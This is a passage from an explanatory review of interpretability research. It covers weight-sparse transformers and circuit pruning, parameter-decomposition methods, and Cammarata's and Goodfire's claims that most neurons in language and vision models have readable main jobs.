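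The models also have a milder limit on activations. At most a quarter of the values can be nonzero at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. The models are therefore not a test of sparse weights alone, although Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also made the residual stream's activations sparser.

Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in a dense transformer, because rotating its coordinates would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single coordinate, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel, represents.

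### Finding circuits by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks to test whether the resulting networks were easier to understand. Each task has two possible continuations. In one, a variable holds either a set or a string, and the model has to choose between ".add" and "+=". In another, the model has to use a file's name to choose whether the program should open the file for reading or for writing.

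In this view, a circuit consists of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

For each task, a pruning program gives every node i a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if an adjustable number τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The node's activation xᵢ becomes

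sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is its average over the training text. Switching a node off thus fixes it at its average. The program adjusts the numbers τᵢ to minimise

task loss + λ Σᵢ sᵢ

so it looks for a small set of nodes that can still do the task. A switch jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, so the program substitutes a smooth curve when it calculates gradients. It then searches for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and every token position, which means that the program can't choose a different circuit for each example.

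The main comparison was between a sparse model and a dense one that predicted Python equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks. Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent by definition, because a dense circuit that keeps 20 channels and 20 neurons that read from them has 400 edges between them, even if few of those edges matter.

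A replication by Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, avoids this problem by counting nodes instead of edges. Using models trained on short stories, Drori found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges. However, Drori also questioned whether the pruning method finds the computation the full model performs.

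Across the tasks, as in the quotation-mark example, Gao and colleagues found that the circuits worked alone and that the model did badly without them, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary. Their necessity is the more informative result, because the pruning program searches for sufficient circuits but does nothing to make the rest of the network fail. It also makes it unlikely that another part of the network holds a complete backup copy.

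### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. The prompts differ only in the kind of quotation mark that opens the string.

1. The embedding of the opening token puts a signal in one residual channel for a double quotation mark and in another for a single one.
2. Two neurons in layer 0 read one of these channels each, and both write to the same two further channels. The first of these, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The second, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
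3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string.
4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The paper's text sometimes refers to the detector and the classifier as neurons, but its diagram shows them as residual channels that the same two neurons write to. Two edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, and three run through the attention head.

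The head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query from the last token by a key from the earlier one. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then averages the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant. Suppose the opening mark scores 6 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. The opening mark's share is then e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are zero, the head outputs +0.95 or −0.95, and the words inside the string hardly affect that output.

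The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and the head's two channels. Some of the other 32 may matter for other text, so Gao and colleagues also looked at the nodes' activity on the whole training distribution. The channel that receives the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked that channel as an especially clear example, and some other nodes in the circuit did not keep a single meaning outside the task.

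### Counting brackets, and a predicted mistake

In a second task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. A channel in layer 2 detects opening brackets. The attention head it belongs to attends about equally to every token, so the head outputs the detector's average over the whole context. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then produces the double bracket only if the average is high enough.

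Averaging opening brackets over the context is less reliable than counting them, because the average also depends on the context's length. In a 20-token context, a flat list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.05, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. If the nested list grows until the context is 40 tokens long, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistakenly close it with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment above a flat list should cause the opposite mistake by raising the average.

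Gao and colleagues tested both predictions and found them correct. On long nested lists, even the unpruned model gave the wrong answer, and its errors closely followed the decline of the depth signal. This is better evidence than the circuit's success on its own task, because the pruning program had not used these inputs to choose the circuit.

Dense models of similar ability also did worse on long lists, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the weakness is not unique to sparse models. The dense models may well average brackets in the same way, but the shared error doesn't prove it, since a model that miscounted for some other reason would also do worse on long lists. To test this, researchers would need to find a depth signal inside the dense model and check that it fades as the list grows. More generally, sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, which is some evidence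 that they are similar. Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to link the two kinds of model directly, by training "bridges" between their activations.

### What remains tangled

The diagram of the bracket circuit has only seven nodes and four edges. It omits 283 edges that connect the six channels it relies on to the rest of the network, along with 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that have another 1,217 edges. To simplify the circuit this far, Gao and colleagues removed components that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations by hand to compensate, though they warn that rescaling can hide superposition. To check one of the removed components, they replaced its output with a multiple of an earlier signal. This did about 80% less damage to the model's predictions than deleting the output, so the component was mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

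Gao and colleagues could explain only part of a third circuit. When a program contains the line "current = set()", one attention head copies the variable's name to the token "set()". When "current" appears again later, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. The circuit uses seven attention channels, which have 100 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers thought this circuit might be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance, and that the bracket circuit likely would be too. They were more hopeful about the string circuit. They chose all three because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day, so the three probably give too favourable an impression of the other 17 tasks.

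Gao and colleagues report that networks with few connections still spread concepts over several nodes that also do other work, especially in harder tasks, though much less than dense models do. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) released a public viewer for one of these models in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. One neuron they show is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function name "sorted", which resembles the opposite pairs in the toy models of superposition. Gao and colleagues suggest that some overlap may remain because a little superposition is useful to a network, or because their models are still too narrow, with thousands of channels where large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

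The size of an activation can matter too. A label such as "inside a list" is incomplete if the node has one value outside lists, another in a flat list and a third in a nested one. To see how often this happens, Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values. Many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made this replacement work better, but also made the circuits larger. The network with the smallest circuits may therefore not have the nodes that are easiest to describe.

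These models are small and do simple tasks. Sparser models also predict text less well than denser models of the same total size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could cover everything a single weight does. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text like its training data, and recorded the passages where its predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python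 functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function returned true whenever the current token was "import" or "from".

To score a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f was true and measured the model's loss, CE_f. With CE₀ for the loss of the intact model and ΔCE for the increase when the weight is missing everywhere,

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

They calculated the same quantity with the weight present only where f was false, and called it the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350, and restoring it only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.341, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.349, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75. A function that was always true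 would score 1 without explaining anything, so they rejected any function that was true at more than half of positions. Under that rule, a random function can be expected to score at most 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each chosen function on text not used to write or select it. The stricter "robust" test required a reliably high score across ten further samples. The percentages below are shares of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled.

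| Model | Training text | Weights | Passed on new text | Passed robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Python | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | Short stories | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | Short stories | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Varied text | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one had about six times as many robustly described weights as the dense one. Python may be easier to describe with short rules than English, which could partly explain why Gao and colleagues' model did best.

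Noise could also explain the gap. A single weight in a dense network usually has a tiny effect, so its score can depend heavily on the sample of text. In Pythia, less than half of the variation in scores between weights was stable from one sample to another, against 85 to 90% in the sparse models. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared only weights with effects of similar size. Changing which language model wrote the functions shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

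Describing single weights can reveal more than describing the neuron they feed. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Among the 20 strongest of its 86 input weights, six respond to speech verbs and push its activation up, while three respond to verbs such as "thought" and "believed" and push it down. Others respond to punctuation or to words like "would". The neuron's activation combines all of these, so no one could separate them from the activation alone.

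Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Some probably failed because the functions could use only nearby tokens and could not express a property such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. The pass rates therefore probably underestimate how many weights have a simple role. A function that passes still shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes to the computation. In dense networks, the near-zero pass rates suggest that single weights are the wrong unit to describe, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allow that learned combinations of weights may have recognisable roles.

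## The weight-decomposition view: read groups of weights across layers

Some researchers look for such combinations of weights in ordinary dense networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the natural parts of a network are its mechanisms, the separate steps of its computation, and that one mechanism may run through many neurons and several layers. It gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism. Removing that mechanism would change the network's output only on inputs where the network needs the fact.

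Mechanisms in this sense can share a weight, with each contributing part of its value. A weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.3 from one mechanism and 0.2 from another, much as a neuron's activation can combine several features.

### What activations leave out

Activations are the results of a network's computations, and Goodfire argues in a summary of its work on weights that reading them doesn't immediately explain those computations. Braun and colleagues illustrated the problem with a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the matrix describes the layer completely. But a transcoder trained on the layer can keep lowering its loss through feature splitting, so its description of the layer can grow without limit. The extra latents reflect the structure of the training data and add no information about the layer.

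A variant of the pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, has the same problem on a small scale. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the stored vector and the readout. A sparse autoencoder trained on this matrix's output would presumably find the same five features. But the matrix acts the same way on all five, and two pieces are enough to describe it, one per dimension.

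Braun and colleagues also proposed defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Car or cat" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. This definition still depends on data, because researchers can identify mechanisms only by checking which parts of the weights a network needs for which inputs.

### Splitting the weights into components

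Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts from a trained network f with N weights, written as one long list θ. It creates a set of components P₁, P₂ and so on, each with a value for every weight in the network. Training then adjusts the components, but not the network, to reduce three losses:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) |θ − Σ_c P_c|²

L_minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

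L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l,m |λ_c,l,m|ᵖ

The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the original weights. Despite its name, it compares weights and not behaviour.

To compute the minimality loss, the program uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on input x. This estimate is the component's attribution. The program adds the k components with the largest attributions to get κ(x), runs the network with κ(x) as its weights, and measures the difference D between the new output and the original one.

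The simplicity loss applies to the same k components, for which s_c(x) is 1. The numbers λ_c,l,m are the singular values of component c's matrix in layer l, and the matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Because p is between 0 and 1, the loss favours low ranks. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. Without this loss, the whole network could count as one component.

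The pentagon network's matrix W has five columns, one per feature, so it should split into five components, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 3 is present, the network needs only the third column. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, cannot find these five components because it gives at most two for a matrix with two rows.

### Replacing attributions with random ablation

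The attribution-based method had three practical problems. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. The results depended heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. And gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

Stochastic parameter decomposition addresses all three. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents, which researchers can later group across layers. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Small trained networks replace the attributions and the fixed k by predicting each subcomponent's causal importance g_c, a number between 0 and 1, for each input. The program then multiplies the subcomponent by

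m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear.

One loss penalises any change in the network's output, which pushes the importances up. Another penalises the sum of |g_c|ᵖ, which pushes them down. Only subcomponents that the network needs should therefore keep a high importance. The faithfulness loss remains, but the simplicity loss is no longer necessary because every subcomponent already has rank one.

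### Recovering known answers in toy networks

Both methods found the columns of the pentagon network and of a larger one that stores 40 features in ten dimensions. The attribution-based components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.996, but were 7 to 11% too short. The stochastic method's directions were correct to three decimal places, and its lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. On the network with an inserted identity matrix, the stochastic method split that matrix into just two pieces, while the attribution-based method failed.

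A harder test used the network described earlier, in which 50 neurons approximate 100 ReLU functions. Both methods split its input weights into 100 components, one per function, even though each function uses several neurons. When the researchers divided the neurons between two layers, the components spanned both layers. The stochastic method also worked with three layers, though its results for the deeper networks varied with the random seed.

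The attribution-based method divided the output weights into about 100 components, while the stochastic method found one large component of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the stochastic method's result is correct and that a poor choice of k caused the other. But they had originally been unsure which result to expect, so the output weights were not really a test against a known answer.

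### Why the ablations became adversarial

When researchers tried the stochastic method on language models, they found that random ablation was too weak a test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme example to show what a decomposition has to rule out. Suppose each training input has its own component, built to produce the right output on that input, and one leftover component makes the total match the network's weights. Keeping only the component for the current input would reproduce the output perfectly, but the components would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. They still sum to the network's weights, so excluding them takes a further requirement, that the output stay the same whichever of the supposedly unneeded components remain.

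Nobody can test every combination, and random ones can miss the worst. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents affect a token's score, half raising it by 0.1 and half lowering it by 0.1. Under random ablation their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that lower it changes the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions could do worse than random guessing under such ablations if they were trained without an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging ablations during training. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds one. It also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important very often, which encourages splitting a subcomponent with two unrelated functions into two.

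An unrestricted search over ablations would be too strict a test, because it could make the small errors from superposition add up instead of cancelling. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same ablations for every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise in a single text. They say they don't know how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

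### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into up to 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and an average of 205 had some importance at each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

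| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together nearly reproduce the model, but those marked as important at each token leave out a good deal of what it learned. Adversarial ablation, which searches for the most harmful way to ablate the others, does more damage. After 20 steps of search, the model's predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40. Some subcomponents marked as unimportant can therefore still matter a great deal in combination.

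Transcoders trained in the usual way reproduced the model less well than the decomposition for a given number of active parts. That comparison favoured the decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues had trained to preserve the model's final output. When they trained transcoders for the same goal, the best ones increased the loss by less than the decomposition did, about 0.23 against 0.42 in one comparison. But some of these transcoders, which had been trained on the original model's activations, raised the loss by about 3 when they received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. The decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every set-up.

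When the number of available subcomponents rose from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number in use also stayed nearly constant, at 6,500 to 7,000 by a different count, while the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This supports the claim that weight decomposition avoids feature splitting.

Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick the odd one out among text examples. After they filtered out weak importances, the model did about as well with subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder latents. Some of the clearest results concern attention, which transcoders have struggled to decompose. In layer 1, several heads attend to recent tokens, and one pair of subcomponents accounts for much of this behaviour in all of them. Removing the pair's interaction destroyed the heads' attention to recent tokens.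 A researcher who studied each head separately would have had to explain the same behaviour several times.

There is less evidence for mechanisms that span several layers. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the method they developed for grouping subcomponents. One group they describe combines subcomponents from layers 1 and 2 that respond to opening angle brackets. More often, they traced how individual subcomponents influence one another on a particular prompt. For "The princess lost her crown", they kept 150 subcomponents involved in predicting "her". One of the main pathways carries information about gender from "princess" to the next token, and removing its final subcomponent changed the top prediction to "his".

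They also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had deliberately chosen an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

### Cost, settings and uniqueness

The attribution-based method could, in the worst case, need memory that grows with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues replied that simpler components would need much less, and that training sparse dictionaries for every layer might take even more computing resources. Using rank-one pieces has since solved much of the memory problem, but the method remains computationally demanding. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. They propose more efficient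 training, and decomposing a model only for the kind of text a researcher cares about. The team's post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Results from a 67-million-parameter model are weak evidence for that, and in the paper the team expects larger models to require further improvements.

The methods have become less sensitive to their settings. The attribution-based method worked only for a narrow range of settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey removed k, the most troublesome one. The adversarial method still usually needs extensive tuning of two learning rates and the penalty on importance. If that penalty is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore provide a detailed training recipe,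 and they report that the number of available subcomponents matters much less.

A more basic problem is that the components may not be unique, which matters if they are meant to be the network's natural parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to preserve the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, while those trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81.

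Some disagreement between runs is harmless, since many different pairs of rank-one pieces, for instance, add up to the same identity matrix. But this explains only part of the disagreement, because grouping the pieces should then have made the runs agree, and whole groups had a similarity of only 0.32, barely more than the 0.28 for single subcomponents when both directions count together.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. On that view, a decomposition could still help predict the effect of an edit, but a researcher could not assume its components are the only correct way to divide the network.

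## The readable-neuron view: most neurons already have one main job

The architecture fixes a model's neurons, so two researchers who study the same model start with the same list, and neither has to train a second network to get it. Most of the field turned away from neurons because so many of them looked polysemantic. In the October 2026 essay that started the present dispute, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence, although he calls his own view a working hypothesis.

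Cammarata describes superposition as a second principle of learning. A network would first group related things in the same neuron, then pack unrelated things together once it ran out of neurons. It could do this in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which things shared a neuron would reveal almost nothing about the network. He now thinks neurons group related things throughout, and that researchers often failed to see how those things were related.

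### How a neuron branches out

Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, adds something similar during training, and then adds something similar to that. His main example is a language-model neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains "iy", and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection between them.

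The idea goes back to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper Cammarata worked on before he had watched neurons grow during training. He has since watched them and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade press account of the essay, describes how a vision neuron might spread in the same way. The neuron first responds to the yellow flowers of oilseed rape, then also to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli.

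Under either theory, one neuron can respond to things that look unrelated, but the theories differ in how long a description of the neuron has to be. A researcher can only list the things it responds to if they are arbitrary, whereas a short description of the starting point and its branches may be enough if each response grew out of another.

A person can connect almost any two concepts given enough steps, as the route from rape flowers to broccoli suggests. A chain worked out afterwards is therefore weak evidence. The training history allows a stricter test, because the explanation requires the neuron to learn the intermediate steps first. If the neuron had learned "do it yourself" before "diy", the explanation would be wrong for that neuron. Researchers could also ask people to connect random pairs of concepts and check whether those chains are longer than the ones in real neurons.

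### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Cammarata helped to produce the best-known evidence for tangled neurons, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers relied heavily on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. According to Leiphone, the classifier's training data contained so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team constrained the program to stay close to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most strongly.

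With these methods, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts turned out to respond to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The flames and spray are the most informative examples because they would be expected if the neuron detects a V shape, but not if it detects cats and cars. However, the standard description of this neuron also includes cats' legs, which the V shape has to explain too. Counting how often the V-shape reading predicts the neuron's response would be more convincing than giving examples. If that reading is right, V shapes should activate the neuron in pictures without cats or cars, and a round-faced cat seen from the front should activate it much less than a fox does.

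The other case is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 and published the following year in *Zoom In*, the paper that introduced superposition to many researchers. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

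Leiphone reports that when AI agents traced the signals and ablated parts of the circuit, the team found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera and has left-right symmetry. This is true of both a dog looking at the photographer and a car seen from the front. The signal then continues to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. On this reading, the car circuits use it as information about which way the object is facing, so they don't need to recover a hidden car from it.

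This was the only circuit of its kind in the paper, and Cammarata knows of no other published since. If the new reading holds, there is very little evidence from vision models for this sort of storage. The new reading doesn't affect the evidence from language models. Gurnee and colleagues' early-layer neurons, which jointly identify compound words, still need a separate explanation.

### Retraining the network

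Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made them look worse than they were. Since 2014, engineers have changed the design of vision networks to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata applied such changes to InceptionV1, without enlarging it or changing its training data, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

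He also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers came out messy again, so better tools can't explain all of the improvement. Even in those layers, when Cammarata followed the least readable neurons he could find, he saw them take on related concepts rather than random ones.

The result is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the mess in that layer. The original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there and sorts images into 1,000 classes, so it had roughly enough neurons to give each class its own. For the same reason, a clean last layer in such a network is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more things than they have neurons.

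Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had more general concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

In a more extreme experiment, he shrank an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information can't bypass the ten neurons. Leiphone reports that all ten were readable and that each detected a broader range of features than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle, and two neurons for circles replaced a more detailed set.

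The superposition view may not predict anything different here, because only rare features shared dimensions in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, and curves are common in photographs. A curve at one angle in one spot is less common, though. It would also help to know whether the next layer can still recover a curve's angle from the pattern across the ten neurons. If so, the neurons carry more information than their labels describe; otherwise, the network has lost the finer distinctions, as Cammarata believes.

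Leiphone adds that features extracted by a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the features researchers have been extracting may be artefacts of the tool. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because the dictionaries trained on a chess-playing transformer captured structure that the model had learned.

### An audit of a language model

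Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Its neurons are gated, so the audits score each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately.

| What the audit found | Estimated share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| No explanation yet | about 2–4% |

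Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Earlier work found far fewer readable neurons. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* graded the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure an improvement in any one of them. Running the new audit on the old language models would help separate these causes.

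Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also affects the result. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on French text and strongly negative on chess notation. The audit would record two poles with one job each, but under the usual definition the neuron is polysemantic. The opposite pair in the toy models is arranged the same way. A layer could therefore get a perfect score in the audit and still represent twice as many features as it has neurons.

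Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on two other choices. One is what counts as a single thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. The other is how weak an activation to include. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. In his experience, lowering the threshold mostly adds related things and seldom makes the neuron unintelligible. When he looked more closely at strong activations alone, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were relatively small.

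Cammarata would rather judge each neuron over its own natural range than apply one percentile to all of them. That may suit the neurons better, but an auditor would have to make a separate decision for each one, and two auditors could reach different totals. He treats the 90% figure as a rough estimate, and included it partly because early reviewers of the essay wanted a number.

The tool's mistakes can make the 90% figure too low. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs because the tool assessed each firing using only the text before it. Cammarata then noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. Ignoring weak activations can instead make the figure too high. In an audit of strong activations, the toy-model neurons that had one main feature and weaker responses to others would count as having one job, although the network was using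 them to compute in superposition. The 90% figure is therefore most informative if the model makes little use of weak activations.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by what they do

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire studied that question in the technical paper that accompanies the essay, published in November 2026. Tigges and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predicts text nearly as well without its weakest neuron activations. Neurons in that model have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

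Tigges and colleagues then asked how many jobs a neuron has. They judged this mainly by its role in the computation, and treated the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question. For each firing they studied, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later parts of the network used the result, which gave them a small circuit. They then clustered the neuron's circuits, grouping firings with similar causes and effects into what they call modes.

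Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of the neuron's causal effect. The others had a few modes that the method could tell apart. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", though that may not be why they share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

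This is a better definition of a job than a list of texts, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. But it still requires deciding which differences matter. The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel presumably has different causes in the two cases but much the same effect, so the number of modes would depend on how much weight the clustering gives to causes and to effects. A rare mode can also matter a great deal when it occurs. For example, the Colorado neuron's main job doesn't explain what the neuron does in a passage about tornadoes.

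### Testing the descriptions

To find out whether people can put these jobs into words, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. The researchers then tested what another model could do with only a description.

The judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the passages that didn't activate it were random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is seldom about Colorado, so a description could pass without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron, but also 49,950 that don't, so fewer than 2% of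 its picks would be correct.

A harder test involved predicting the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the share of all the damage is lower. For example, if ablation did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were repairable, the descriptions would have repaired about 58. Even so, this is stronger evidence than the detection test, because a description has to capture how much the neuron fires as well as when, and the score is based on the model's own predictions.

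The agents' descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. A description that only summarised the examples already seen would be unlikely to do this. This result shows that the described input activates the neuron, but the neuron could also have a second job that the description leaves out.

Tigges and colleagues report that, across their tests, the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on that firing and the more precisely they can describe it. Their figures therefore support the claim that neurons have readable main jobs, but are much less informative about what neurons do when they fire weakly.

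### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Goodfire benefits commercially if customers believe that models can be understood, because it sells tools for understanding them. Its research platform, Silico, costs $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. But the Qwen models are openly available, so others can repeat the measurements. Several groups outside the company had also reached related conclusions using other methods.

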